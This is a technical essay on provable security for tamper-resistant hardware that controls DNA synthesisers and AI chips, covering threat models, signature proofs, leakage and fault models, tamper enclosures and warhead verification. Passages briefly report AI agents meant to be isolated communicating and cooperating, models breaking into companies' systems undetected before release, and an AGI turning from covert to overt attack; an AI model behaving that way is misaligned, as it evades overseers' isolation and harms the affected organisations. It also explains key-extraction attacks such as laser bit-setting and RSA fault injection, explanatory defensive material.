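*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers tamper-protected hardware that would let AI developers prove what they use their chips for. It classifies attackers partly by whether they mind getting caught. A covert attacker cheats only if the cheating can stay secret, while an overt attacker doesn't care whether it is discovered.

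*Provably Compliant Hardware* assumes that a company evading its own country's rules does so covertly. Any employee might report the company, so it can involve only a few it trusts, although dozens took part in Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. A state that secretly violates a treaty might use hundreds of specialists. It may also have helped design the hardware, which would let it plant a subtle weakness, such as an enclosure that a particular kind of laser can defeat. A state that openly breaks the treaty could use thousands of experts.

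In the terms of the theorem, the difference lies in the forbidden outcome. Against a covert attacker, a designer needs to show only that

$$\Pr[\text{a violation occurs and nobody detects it}] \le \varepsilon$$

Seals that reliably show tampering could be enough for this. Against an overt attacker, the words "and nobody detects it" must be removed, so the hardware must disable itself before the attacker takes control.

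The guard device has to withstand overt attackers, because terrorists who have stolen a synthesiser won't mind if an inspector later finds a broken seal. An AGI might begin covertly and become overt once nobody could stop it. The risk of whistleblowers keeps human conspiracies small, but it might do little to limit a large group of cooperating AI agents.

The number of devices an attacker needs also matters. Petrie and Aarne note that one compromised chip may be enough to steal data, whereas evading limits on computing could require thousands or millions. They therefore aim for hardware that makes cheating not worthwhile for most actors in most circumstances. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent, crediting it with making secret violations less attractive. The example is discouraging, because the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after signing.

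For DNA synthesis, one compromised machine could be enough. If an attack on a guard device works once in 10,000 attempts, and attackers try it independently on 10,000 devices, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is 63%. This is a reason to assume strong attackers even for an ordinary laboratory's machine. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, similarly think that AI chips may have to resist physical attacks by states.

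### Any agent that obeys the laws of physics

Omohundro's strongest adversary class contains every agent that obeys the laws of physics. Taken literally, this definition removes most of the limits in the table of fields, since the attacker may have any equipment and any amount of energy that physics allows.

Tegmark and Omohundro accept that an adversary who uses enough energy can probably destroy any hardware, so liveness cannot be guaranteed against this class of adversary. A guard device also cannot guarantee that nobody makes unauthorised DNA, because an attacker with unlimited means could rewire the synthesiser or build another one.

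Some useful claims still hold, mostly about secrets. The guard device contains the authority's public key but not its signing key. An attacker could take the device apart atom by atom and still know no more about the signing key than someone who had downloaded the public key. This follows from the design and requires no model of the case. If each guard device has its own independently chosen key, an attacker who captures 50 devices learns nothing about the key in the next one. A destroyed guard device cannot seal commands, so an attacker who only destroys it stops the synthesiser but does not gain control of it.

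Protecting the key inside a captured device is harder. Suppose that the key lies 5 centimetres behind the wall of the case and the device erases it when something breaks through. If the laws of physics are the only limit on the attack, it could travel at the speed of light and reach the key in 0.17 nanoseconds, less than one clock cycle of a typical processor. The jet from a shaped explosive charge travels at roughly 10 kilometres per second and would take about 5 microseconds. A designer might be able to prove that the device erases the key before such a jet reaches it, but only after adding a limit on speed to the adversary class. As with the lock, such a limit is safer than a list of permitted tools, since an AGI might invent tools that are not on the list.

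Physics also limits computation. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. A computer that erased one bit for each of $2^{128}$ candidate keys would need about $10^{18}$ joules, roughly 1% of the electricity that the world generates in a year. An attacker limited only by physics could use that much energy. With a 256-bit key, the figure rises to about $3 \times 10^{56}$ joules, far more than the Sun will emit in its lifetime. However, a computer that avoids erasing bits could in principle use less energy, and a quantum computer could search in far fewer steps, so the definition of the class still has to specify which kinds of computation are allowed.

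### How capable an AGI to assume

Tegmark and Omohundro treat the abilities of current AI as a lower bound on those of a future AGI. That bound is already high. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated and cooperated. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models had broken into real companies' systems, and that its tests before release had given no sign of misalignment that severe.

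Designers should assume many attackers who coordinate and share everything they learn. They also shouldn't exclude an ability from the adversary class merely because no AI has used it in a test. A better reason to exclude one is that something physical prevents it, such as the lack of any wire between the device and a network.

The commenter on *Provably Safe AI* who had worked on provable security in cryptography also asked whether any expert in formal methods thought it feasible to define classes of AI-driven attack in the near future. Omohundro had already said that defining these classes was part of the research he was calling for. Defining them is difficult, but less so for a device with one data cable and one simple rule than for banking or voting, which Omohundro also hopes to protect.

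### People who can be persuaded or coerced

Tegmark and Omohundro, who rejected human guards as corruptible, also warn that giving small groups too much power makes them targets. Secure hardware shifts this danger to the people who sign orders, repair the devices and work in the factories that make them. An attacker who persuades the authority to sign a dangerous sequence doesn't have to break the guard device.

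A proof can account for people the attacker might sway without predicting what would sway them. The usual method is to assume that the attacker controls a certain number of people of its choice and gains all their knowledge and abilities. This covers bribery, blackmail and arguments that nobody has thought of. If an authorisation needs signatures from any three of five officials, a designer can prove that an attacker who controls any two of them cannot produce a valid authorisation. The designer still has to assume that the attacker controls no more than two officials, which no theorem can establish.

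Suppose that an AGI has a 10% chance of winning over each official and that the five outcomes are independent. The chance that it wins over at least three is then

$$10 \times 0.1^3 \times 0.9^2 + 5 \times 0.1^4 \times 0.9 + 0.1^5 \approx 0.9\%$$

This is more than $10^{24}$ times the chance of guessing the 128-bit code, so a longer code would not make the whole system meaningfully more secure. Requiring all five signatures would reduce the figure to 1 in 100,000, but one sick official could then hold up every order. The assumption that the officials act independently is also doubtful, because an argument or a forged emergency that convinces one may convince the rest.

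The model also has to include the people who can change the rules. If one minister appoints all five officials, an attacker needs to blackmail only the minister.

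## Cryptographic proofs for hardware that leaks or is tampered with

An attacker who cannot win over enough officials could try to forge the authority's signature instead. The argument that forgery is infeasible depends on a reduction, a proof that any successful forging method could be used to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers assume to be hard.

### Turning a forger into a solver

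Leslie Lamport's 1979 signature scheme is simple enough to show the whole argument. It uses a one-way function $H$, which anyone can compute but nobody knows how to reverse. Suppose the authority wants to sign an order for 128 letters of DNA. Each letter takes two bits, so the order is 256 bits long.

1. For each of the 256 positions, the authority picks two random secrets, one that stands for 0 and one that stands for 1. It publishes the value of $H$ for all 512 secrets as its public key.
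2. To sign the order, the authority reveals one secret per position, the one that stands for the order's bit there.
3. The guard device applies $H$ to each revealed secret and checks the results against the public key.

Any other order differs from this one in at least one position, so a forger has to supply a secret that the authority never revealed.

Suppose somebody writes a program that manages this with probability $\varepsilon$. A mathematician has a value $y$ and wants an input $x$ with $H(x) = y$. The mathematician makes up 511 secrets, computes their public values, puts $y$ in the one remaining place, chosen at random, and runs the forging program against this key. The program can't tell $y$ from the other public values, so it can't avoid it. If the forgery succeeds, there is at least a 1 in 512 chance that the genuine signature did not need the missing secret and the forged one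 did. In that case the forgery contains $x$. The mathematician therefore solves the problem with a probability $\delta$ of at least $\varepsilon/512$, which means that

$$\varepsilon \le 512\,\delta.$$

If nobody can reverse $H$ with a probability above $2^{-100}$ in a given time, nobody can forge an authorisation with a probability above $2^{-91}$ in roughly the same time. The proof doesn't depend on how the forging program works, so it also holds if an AGI wrote the program.

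A Lamport key can safely sign only one order, because a second signature would reveal both secrets at many positions. The American standard SLH-DSA, published in 2024, uses a similar construction but allows a practically unlimited number of signatures.

### Proofs that need no hardness assumption

The guard device's seal on a start command can do without any unsolved problem. Suppose the guard device and the synthesiser share two random numbers $a$ and $b$, both below a prime $p$. The guard device seals a command, written as a number $m$, by computing

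$$t = am + b \pmod p.$$

An attacker who has seen $m$ and its seal $t$ wants to seal a different command $m'$. Every value of $a$ is still possible, and each goes with exactly one $b$. The seal on $m'$ would be $t + a(m' - m)$, which takes every value from 0 to $p-1$ exactly once as $a$ varies. If $p = 7$ and command 1 has the seal 5, then the seal on command 2 is $5 + a$, which could be any value from 0 to 6. The attacker's best guess succeeds with probability $1/p$, even with unlimited computing power. For a prime just above $2^{128}$, that is about $3 \times 10^{-39}$.

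Each command needs a fresh pair of numbers. A guard device that handled ten commands an hour for 20 years would use about 1.75 million pairs. At 32 bytes per pair, these would take up about 56 megabytes, which the manufacturer could load into both machines before delivery.

The authority could share random numbers with each guard device in the same way, but anyone who opened the device could then forge authorisations for it. Using a public key instead avoids this, but security then depends on the assumption that some computational problem is hard to solve.

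### Two hypotheses that fell in 2026

Hardness assumptions can turn out to be false. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two that computer scientists had relied on for years. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of $n$ numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about $n^2$ steps, and decades of research had not lowered the exponent. The all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) problem is to find the shortest route between every two of $n$ points in a network, which takes about $n^3$ steps with the standard method. The hypotheses were that no algorithm could lower these exponents. Anthropic's Claude found an algorithm that does, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it to reach 1.9992 and 2.9995. Claude then verified the main results in Lean.

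For a million numbers, $n^{1.9992}$ is only about 1% less than $n^2$, and that ignores constant factors that Alman and Vassilevska Williams call enormous. But the hypotheses were about the exponent, so any reduction in it refutes them.

If a problem turns out to be easier than believed, reductions can make other problems easier too. Researchers had shown that a fast way to find which links of a sparse network belong to triangles would also give fast ways to solve 3SUM and shortest paths, and they took this as strong evidence that the triangle problem was hard. Claude's algorithm solves a lopsided version of the triangle problem, and the old reductions turned it into faster methods for dozens of other problems. Lamport's reduction would likewise remain valid if someone learned to reverse $H$. It shows that forging is about as hard as reversing $H$, but gives no evidence that reversing $H$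 is hard.

Ordinary digital signatures do not depend on either hypothesis. 3SUM can be solved in $n^2$ steps, whereas a signature needs a problem whose difficulty grows fast enough that a modest key size makes it infeasible to solve. Alman and Vassilevska Williams also point out that fast algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths had long been known in certain more powerful models of computation. No such results exist for the best-known surviving hypothesis, which concerns the satisfiability of logical formulas.

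### AI against signatures and ciphers

AI has weakened a real signature scheme too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports an attack on HAWK, a candidate in a competition run by the US standards institute NIST for signatures that resist quantum computers. The attack exploits a symmetry in the lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions) on which HAWK is based. Nobody had noticed this symmetry, although experts had examined HAWK for more than two years. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*, the model Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in 60 hours for about $100,000, guided by a researcher who did not specialize in this kind of cryptography.

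The designers of HAWK-512 aimed for 128 bits of security, meaning that an attack should take about $2^{128}$ steps. Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, puts its security under the new attack at 108 bits at most, and speculatively as low as 81. A loss of 20 bits reduces the work by a factor of about a million, but the attack is still impractical. On a 96-core server, the attack recovers keys for HAWK-256, a small version the designers published as a challenge, in 3 hours and 42 minutes. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* adds that the attack does not carry over to the other candidates or to lattice cryptography in general.

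The same model sped up an attack on AES, the most widely used cipher, by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack works only on a version with 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling. The model found no attack on the full cipher, which Aumasson considers at least as significant as the speedup.

An AI can also look for errors in the security proof instead of attacking the assumption behind it. *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) reports tests of five leading models on 191 tasks. The models broke between 65% and 86% of the schemes with known practical attacks. They also found an error in the published security proof of an encryption scheme called KINDI. A designer who relies on a reduction should therefore have a computer check it.

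Designers can prepare for some of these losses. A scheme built for 256-bit security would still be far too hard to break if it lost 20 bits. The guard device could also require two signatures on each order, one based on lattices and one on hash functions, so that a forger would have to break two unrelated schemes.

### Five axioms about leakage

Lamport's reduction does not cover forgers who can take physical measurements of the hardware. The mathematician has to show the forging program everything a real forger would see, which is easy if that is only a public key and a signature. But a real forger might also measure how much power the authority's computer draws while it applies $H$ to its secrets. The mathematician would need all 512 secrets to imitate that measurement, and one is missing. The reduction then proves nothing about the real device, even if $H$ is still hard to reverse.

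In 2004 Micali and Reyzin, in *Physically Observable Cryptography*, proposed a general model for attackers who observe a computation physically. It has five axioms:

| Axiom | Meaning for the guard device |
|---|---|
| Only computation leaks | A key that lies unused in memory gives nothing away |
| The same computation leaks differently on different hardware | A proof about the program alone says nothing about leakage |
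| The leak depends on the measurement | The attacker may measure power in one step and radio emissions in the next |
| Leakage is local | A step leaks the same information whatever the device did before it or does later |
| Anyone who knew the device's internal state could efficiently compute the leak | Leakage can reveal secrets but can't solve hard problems for the attacker |

Some familiar theorems fail in this model. Without leakage, if nobody can predict the next bit of a sequence from the earlier ones, nobody can tell the sequence from random bits either. This no longer holds if a device leaks each bit as it produces it. The next bit is still unpredictable, but an attacker who recorded the leak can easily tell the real sequence from a random one, since only the real one matches the recording.

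Micali and Reyzin constructed a generator of unpredictable bits that is secure against every measurement the axioms allow. They make the strong physical assumption that the device can compute a certain one-way function without leaking enough to let anyone reverse it. The security bound is also relative, because any successful method of predicting the bits could be turned into a method of reversing that function on the leaking device.

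The first axiom is false for some hardware. Transistors draw a small current even when nothing is switching, and its size depends on the bits they hold, so a chip with a stopped clock can still leak information. Ordinary memory chips also keep their contents for seconds or longer after losing power, and researchers showed in 2008 that they could recover encryption keys from this leftover data.

### Private circuits

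*Private Circuits*, published by Ishai, Sahai and Wagner a year before Micali and Reyzin's paper, used a simpler model, which limits how much the attacker can see. The attacker has $t$ needles, each of which reads the value on one wire of the circuit. The attacker can move the needles to any wires between clock cycles, but moving them takes too long to do within a cycle.

The defence is to split every secret bit into random shares. A bit $a$ becomes $a_1$ and $a_2$, where $a_1$ is set by a coin toss and $a_2 = a_1 \oplus a$. Here $\oplus$ is "exclusive or", which gives 1 if its inputs differ and 0 otherwise. Each share by itself is random, and $a_1 \oplus a_2$ gives back $a$.

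The circuit then has to compute with the shares without ever putting them together. To reverse a bit, it reverses one of the shares. The difficult case is an AND gate, which must produce shares of $c = ab$ from shares of $a$ and $b$. Multiplying out gives four products, and the obvious way to divide them is

$$c_1 = a_1b_1 \oplus a_1b_2, \qquad c_2 = a_2b_1 \oplus a_2b_2.$$

This gives the right answer but leaks information about $b$, because $c_1$ equals $a_1 b$. If $b$ is 0, the wire carrying $c_1$ is always 0, so an attacker who reads a 1 there knows that $b$ is 1.

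Ishai and colleagues add a fresh random bit $z$:

$$c_1 = a_1b_1 \oplus z, \qquad c_2 = a_2b_2 \oplus \big((z \oplus a_1b_2) \oplus a_2b_1\big)$$

Take $a = 1$ with shares 0 and 1, $b = 1$ with shares 1 and 0, and $z = 1$. Then $c_1 = 0 \oplus 1 = 1$. The outer bracket is $(1 \oplus 0) \oplus 1 = 0$, so $c_2 = 0 \oplus 0 = 0$. Then $c_1 \oplus c_2 = 1 \oplus 0 = 1$, which is correct.

If $a$ and $b$ were split with separate coin tosses, a single needle in this gate reveals nothing about either of them. The product $a_1b_2$ depends on one share of $a$ and one share of $b$, which are both random. Every partial sum includes $z$, so it looks random too. This protection depends on the order of the operations. If a design tool rearranged the formula to compute $a_1b_2 \oplus a_2b_1$ first, the output would not change, so an ordinary refinement proof would accept the new circuit, but that intermediate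 wire would always carry a 0 when $a$ and $b$ are both 0.

To withstand $t$ needles, the general construction uses $2t+1$ shares. A needle on a product such as $a_1b_2$ touches two share numbers, so $t$ needles touch at most $2t$ of them, and at least one share of every secret stays hidden. Ishai and colleagues proved that any circuit with $n$ gates has a protected version whose size is at most a constant times $nt^2$. The simulator in their proof gives each needle the value it would have read if the inputs had been random bits, and these values have exactly the same probabilities as the real ones. The wires therefore leak nothing, so $\varepsilon$ is 0, and the proof needs no hardness assumption.

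Counting operations in the construction gives 24 gates for each original AND gate when the attacker has one needle ($t = 1$), and 396 when the attacker has five ($t = 5$). If the device stores a key from one cycle to the next, the design must allow for twice as many needles, since the attacker can read some shares as they enter the memory and others as they leave it. Protecting such a device against five needles therefore means designing for ten, which takes 1,491 gates per AND gate. Ishai and colleagues mention that many ciphers need only 1,000 to 10,000 gates, so even a 10,000-gate cipher would grow to about 15 million gates, which fits easily on a modern chip.

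The physical assumption is the limit $t$ on the number of probes. Ishai and colleagues justify it by cost, since a probing station with five needles is much more expensive than one with a single needle. That was reasonable for thieves with smartcards, but newer equipment can get around the limit. In *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory*, Krachenfels, Ganji and colleagues (2021) stopped a chip's clock, shone a laser through the back of the chip and imaged the state of all its registers at once. They extracted the full key from a circuit protected by shares. Adding shares doesn't help against an attacker who can image all of them, so a designer would also have to keep light out of the chip or prevent the attacker from stopping the clock.

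### From needles to noise

Most attackers don't probe a chip with needles but measure its power use or hold a coil above it. Either measurement picks up a little of everything at once, blurred by noise. A limit on the number of bits revealed doesn't suit such measurements well, because describing a single power measurement can take gigabytes, most of them noise, as Dziembowski, Faust and Skorski note in *Noisy Leakage Revisited*.

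A better model requires only that each reading be noisy enough. A reading $\nu(X)$ of a random value $X$ is $\delta$-noisy if seeing it changes the distribution of $X$ by at most $\delta$ on average, where the change is half the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of the individual values. In *Unifying Leakage Models*, Duc, Dziembowski and Faust (2014) proved that security against needles implies security against noisy readings.

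For a single bit, the central step of their argument fits in a few lines. Suppose a reading guesses the bit correctly 55% of the time and is equally reliable for 0 and 1. Now imagine a different source of information, which shows the attacker the true bit with probability 0.1 and otherwise shows nothing. An attacker who tosses a coin whenever nothing appears is right with probability

$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.55.$$

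The attacker can thus use the second source to reproduce the first exactly, so the noisy reading is no more useful than a 10% chance of seeing the bit. A circuit that leaks noisily from every wire is therefore at least as secure as one in which needles land at random on, on average, a tenth of the wires. The number of needles is very unlikely to go far above its average, so a circuit that can withstand somewhat more than that is secure except with a small probability.

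The same calculation shows how well shares protect a stored secret. A reading that is right 55% of the time has a correlation of 0.1 with the bit, since it is right 10 percentage points more often than it is wrong. Suppose the guard device stores a key bit as eight shares, and the attacker gets one such reading of each. The attacker learns something only by seeing all eight shares, so the correlation with the key bit is

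$$0.1^8 = 10^{-8}.$$

The attacker's best guess is right with a probability of 0.500000005. Extracting a signal with correlation $c$ from noise takes roughly $1/c^2$ measurements, which is about 100 for an unprotected bit and $10^{16}$ for this one. At a million measurements per second, the attacker would need about 300 years. But if better equipment raised the correlation for each share from 0.1 to 0.5, about 65,000 measurements would be enough. The result depends heavily on the correlation for each share, which someone has to measure on the actual device.

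It also depends on two independence conditions. The noise in the eight readings must be independent, and each reading must depend on only one share. Hardware can easily break the second condition. When a register replaces one share with another, it draws power for every bit that flips, and a bit flips exactly when the shares differ, so the attacker gets a reading of $a_1 \oplus a_2$ instead of the separate shares. If this happened to four pairs of shares, and each such reading had a correlation of 0.1 with the combined value, the correlation with the key bit would be $10^{-4}$. The attack would then take $10^8$ measurements, or less than two minutes. The device must also use new random shares for each measurement, because an attacker who can measure the same shares repeatedly can average the noise away.

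Computing with shares is riskier than storing them. The AND gate of Ishai and colleagues multiplies each share of $a$ by every share of $b$, so with eight shares the attacker gets at least eight readings of each. If every reading has a 10% chance of revealing the share, the attacker has a $1 - 0.9^8$, or 57%, chance of learning a given share and about a 1% chance of learning all eight shares of $a$. With 30 shares, the chance of learning all of them would be 27%. Beyond a certain point, adding shares makes this circuit weaker unless each reading also becomes noisier.

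For computations with $d$ shares, the proof by Duc and colleagues requires the parameter $\delta$ to be below a constant divided by both $d$ and the number of values a share can take, which is 2 for a bit and 256 for a byte. Dziembowski and colleagues removed the dependence on the number of values. They also proved that stored shares are secure for any $\delta$ below 1/16, however many values a share can take. But their proof for computations assumes that one small component of the circuit doesn't leak, an assumption that Duc and colleagues did not need.

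### Why a tampered device must destroy itself

Needles and coils only read from a device, but an attacker who can also change its memory has a simple way to learn the key, however good the cryptography. Suppose a laser can set any chosen bit of the guard device's 128-bit sealing key to 0. The attacker sets the first bit to 0 and submits a genuine order. If the synthesiser accepts the sealed command, the bit was already 0. If the synthesiser rejects it, the bit was 1, and the attacker changes it back. After 128 such tests, the attacker has the whole key.

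An error check on the stored key does not stop this. The guard device would refuse to use an altered key instead of producing a wrong seal, but its refusal tells the attacker the same thing. Gennaro, Lysyanskaya and colleagues (2004), in *Algorithmic Tamper-Proof (ATP) Security*, proved that without further hardware no design can protect a key against an attacker who may alter the memory in any efficiently computable way. Two additions make protection possible:

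- **Self-destruction.** The device erases its key for good when it finds an invalid one in memory.
- **A public key that nobody can alter.** The manufacturer signs the secret key, and the device checks that signature before each use with a public key built into its fixed circuitry. Otherwise the attacker could replace the public key and sign the altered memory too.

Self-destruction soon ends the laser attack. Each bit of a random key is 1 with probability one half, so each test has an even chance of destroying the key. The attacker learns two bits on average and finishes all 128 tests with probability $2^{-128}$, the same as the probability of guessing the key.

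Gennaro and colleagues proved that if a device checks the manufacturer's signature on its key and erases the key when the check fails, an attacker gains almost nothing from tampering with the memory during common tasks such as signing and decryption, unless someone can forge the manufacturer's signatures. They assume that the attacker can't alter the circuitry that checks and erases the key. Engineers of tamper sensors would have to establish whether a device can erase its key in time.

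### Codes that resist tampering

Self-destruction based on signatures needs a hardness assumption. For weaker attackers, an elementary code does not. Suppose the attacker can flip any chosen bits of the memory but can't read them or set them to a chosen value. The guard device stores its key $s$ together with a random number $x$ and the check value

$$t = x^3 + sx.$$

The calculation takes place in a number system with $2^{128}$ elements, in which adding two numbers means taking the exclusive or of their bits. Flipping bits is therefore the same as adding fixed amounts $\Delta_s$, $\Delta_x$ and $\Delta_t$. The altered memory passes the check only if

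$$(x + \Delta_x)^3 + (s + \Delta_s)(x + \Delta_x) = x^3 + sx + \Delta_t.$$

The terms in $x^3$ cancel. If the attacker has changed the key, so that $\Delta_s$ is not 0, the remaining equation in $x$ has degree one or two and therefore at most two solutions. The attacker doesn't know $x$, so the change goes undetected with probability at most $2/2^{128}$. This is an example of the algebraic manipulation detection codes that Cramer, Dodis and colleagues introduced in 2008.

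The laser in the earlier attack is outside this model, because it sets bits to 0 instead of flipping them. Setting a bit to 0 flips it only if it was 1, so the change depends on the secret. Dziembowski, Pietrzak and Wichs designed non-malleable codes for such cases in 2010. If an attacker applies any permitted change $f$ to the encoded key, decoding must give either the original key or a result that has nothing to do with it:

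$$\text{Dec}(f(\text{Enc}(s))) = s \quad\text{or something independent of } s$$

The choice between these two results must not depend on $s$ either. An attacker could still replace the key entirely, but a seal made with an unrelated key reveals nothing about the real one. Slides from Aarhus University (2014) describe using such a code in a device that stores only the encoded key and decodes it each time it runs.

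No code can do this for every possible $f$, since one permitted change would then be to decode the key, add 1 and encode it again. Designers therefore have to assume limits on the attacker. Dziembowski and his co-authors gave an efficient code for attackers who change each bit independently of the others, which covers the laser. Another common restriction is that the encoded key is split between two memories and the attacker can't make the change to one depend on the contents of the other. In both cases the bound needs no hardness assumption, but somebody has to check that the restriction holds in the physical device. For example, an attacker who connected the two memories with a wire would violate the second restriction.

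These theorems are about protecting memory, but an attacker can also disturb a calculation. Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton showed in 1997 that a single error can reveal an RSA signing key. For example, with the tiny public key $N = 77$ and exponent 7, the correct signature on the message 2 is 30, because $30^7$ leaves the remainder 2 after division by 77. Many devices save time by calculating separately with the secret factors of $N$ and combining the results. If a fault spoils only one of these calculations, the device might output 16 instead. Then $16^7$ leaves the remainder 58, and $58 - 2 = 56$ has a common factor of 7 with 77, so the attacker has factored $N$. This method is also fast for keys of practical size. The authority's computer should therefore check every signature before releasing it.

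*Private Circuits II*, by Ishai, Prabhakaran and colleagues, extended protection to the whole calculation. Earlier theorems had assumed that the attacker could not reach some part of the circuit. Here the attacker may alter wires anywhere, with no limit on their total number, and the circuit can still detect the interference and erase its memory before it reveals anything. The model does limit how many wires the attacker can newly alter in each clock cycle, because an attacker who could rewrite the entire circuit at once could make it output the key.

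### Verifying nuclear warheads without learning their design

Cryptographic ideas can also apply directly to physical objects. Inspectors who monitor a disarmament treaty want to confirm that the warheads a country submits are real, but the country (called the "host" in arms control) must not reveal how it builds them. In one older approach, a machine takes secret measurements and displays only "valid" or "invalid". But the inspectors can't be sure that the host hasn't rigged the machine, and the host can't be sure that the machine doesn't record secrets.

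Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014), in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, proposed a method that never records the secret. Neutrons pass through the object and form bubbles in detectors behind it. The host secretly preloads the detectors with bubbles that form a negative of the expected image. If 300 bubbles should form behind a certain spot, the host preloads about 700 there, so a genuine warhead brings the total to about 1,000. Every other detector also ends up at about 1,000, the same count an unloaded detector would show with no object in front of it.

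The inspector randomly assigns the sets of detectors to the objects to prevent the host from matching a fake warhead with a fake negative. One of the objects is a reference warhead the inspector already trusts, perhaps because she picked it herself from a deployed missile. If the other is a fake and the host prepares one negative to match each object, there is a 50% chance that the inspector will mismatch them and expose the fraud. Glaser (2015) gives the inspector's confidence as 50% after one round and 95% after five.

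Two years after the original proposal, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, stated the guarantee precisely and tested it. Their physical assumption is that if an object differs significantly from the reference, there is some angle and neutron energy at which it passes a test against the correct negative with probability at most $\beta$. For $n$ objects including the reference, the host's best strategy in one round then succeeds with probability at most

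$$\frac{1}{n} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)\beta.$$

The first term is the chance that all the negatives happen to match. With ten objects and $\beta = 0.1$, the bound is 0.19, and further rounds lower it.

The secrecy argument again uses a simulator. The bubble counts from a genuine warhead follow a Poisson distribution, the standard pattern for independent random events, with the same known average in every detector. The inspector could have generated such numbers herself with a random-number generator, so she learns nothing from them. Secrecy also depends on the noise. If the host preloaded exactly 700 bubbles every time, only the 300 from the warhead would vary, and after many repetitions an inspector could work out the 300 from the size of the variation. Preloading with neutrons avoids this because the preload varies in the same random way.

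Philippe and colleagues built a stand-in for a warhead from two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium under a cover, and used seven detectors with an expected total of 1,191 bubbles each. When the inspected object matched the reference, the counts scattered around 1,191 about as much as chance predicts. The test clearly exposed three fakes, one with its pattern reversed left to right, one with an extra steel cube and one with a steel cube missing. A fourth fake, with one aluminium cube in place of a steel one, was harder to catch. A genuine object would produce a result that unusual 1.3% of the time, so Philippe and colleagues recommend a stricter criterion or repeated tests for such small differences.

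The experiment supports the assumption about $\beta$ for a few large changes in non-nuclear materials, at one angle and one energy. It can't establish the assumption for every object that a weapons laboratory might devise. For secrecy, the host must prepare the negatives correctly, because any mismatch shows up in the counts, and the inspector must look only at the bubbles and not, for instance, measure the radioactivity that the neutrons induce in the detectors.

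*A physically cryptographic warhead verification system* reports a later experiment that compared objects by their neutron induced nuclear resonances, the neutron energies that particular isotopes absorb. The system leaks a little information, but the paper found that inspectors can infer at most the combined mass and composition of the warhead and a secret filter placed in front of it. Adding one or two kilograms of plutonium to the filter would make that limit too loose to be useful to inspectors.

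Both sides also have to trust the detectors. *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* proposes that the inspector make detectors with an irregular internal structure and privately record how each one scatters laser light from many directions. She can later recognise her own detectors, and the host can X-ray them and cut open a random sample. The protocol only shows that the other objects are the same as the reference warhead, so none of this helps if the reference is a fake.

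## Detecting tampering, and a design for AI chips

The theorems about self-destructing devices assume that a device can erase its key before an attacker reaches the key. The guard device must therefore detect someone drilling into its case, or attacking it in some other way, and wipe the sealing key in time. Engineers have built enclosures for this purpose for decades, but have relied mainly on tests to show that they work.

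### How a tamper-responding enclosure works

A typical enclosure has five parts:

1. A barrier surrounds the electronics.
2. Sensors in and behind the barrier measure signs of an attack. A common type is a mesh of thin conductors whose electrical resistance changes when something cuts it.
3. A decision circuit compares the readings with fixed limits.
4. A battery keeps the sensors and the circuit working when someone unplugs the device.
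5. An erasing circuit destroys the keys when a reading goes outside its limits.

IBM built a well-known example in the 1990s. Smith and Austel (1998) explain in *Trusting Trusted Hardware* that its designers interleaved a sensing membrane with tough material, so that an attack on the material would disturb the membrane. The keys were in a small memory that needed constant battery power. When the membrane changed, a circuit shorted that memory. Switching off the power could be too slow, because memory chips lose their contents gradually, and more slowly when cold. An enclosure may therefore also need a low-temperature sensor.

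Petrie and Aarne also suggest sensors for radiation, lasers, voltage disturbances and rapid changes in temperature. They would let several sensors trigger the erasure independently, so an attacker can't defeat the device by disabling one part. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) puts the device's clock under the same protection. Otherwise, an attacker who slowed the clock could keep using a permission that should have expired.

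Another approach needs no battery. Each time the device starts up, it measures tiny irregularities in the mesh and calculates its key from them. Engineers call such a source of keys a physically unclonable function (PUF), because nobody can manufacture a second mesh with the same irregularities. Drilling through the mesh changes the measurements, so the device can no longer produce the key. But Petrie and Aarne point out that producing the key may take seconds, and that an attacker might read it from the chip while it is in use. They would therefore combine a PUF with active sensors, which can respond in about a millisecond.

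### What a proof of detection would need

Tegmark and Omohundro want proof that no physically possible attack goes undetected. They imagine a device that senses temperature, electric and magnetic fields, radiation, acceleration and pressure, with a precise contract that specifies when it warns other devices and when it erases data.

The proof they want would need a complete list $W$ of the ways to reach the key. For each way $w$, the designer would then have to prove two inequalities:

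$$d_w > \theta_w + n_w \qquad \text{and} \qquad t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{erase}} < t_w$$

Here $d_w$ is the smallest disturbance that an attack of this kind can cause at a sensor, $\theta_w$ is the reading that triggers the alarm, $n_w$ is the largest error in the reading, and $t_w$ is the shortest time in which an attacker can get from the first detectable disturbance to the key.

Davidad points out that physical influences are local and every volume has a surface, so anything that carries information out of a box must cross its surface. He thinks designers should therefore be able to list every way of crossing it and block them all, partly by generating ultrasonic and electromagnetic noise at the surface. The argument is persuasive for a list of broad categories, such as solid objects, light, X-rays, sound, heat and the device's own cables. But it puts no lower limit on the disturbance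 that an attack in each category could cause.

Geometry can sometimes supply that number. Suppose the wall of the guard device contains parallel conducting tracks 0.2 millimetres wide, with gaps of 0.2 millimetres between them. A round hole that doesn't completely sever any track can cover at most one gap and part of the track on either side, so it must be narrower than

$$0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6 \text{ mm}.$$

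Any wider hole breaks a track, whether the attacker uses a drill, a laser or a tool that nobody has invented yet.

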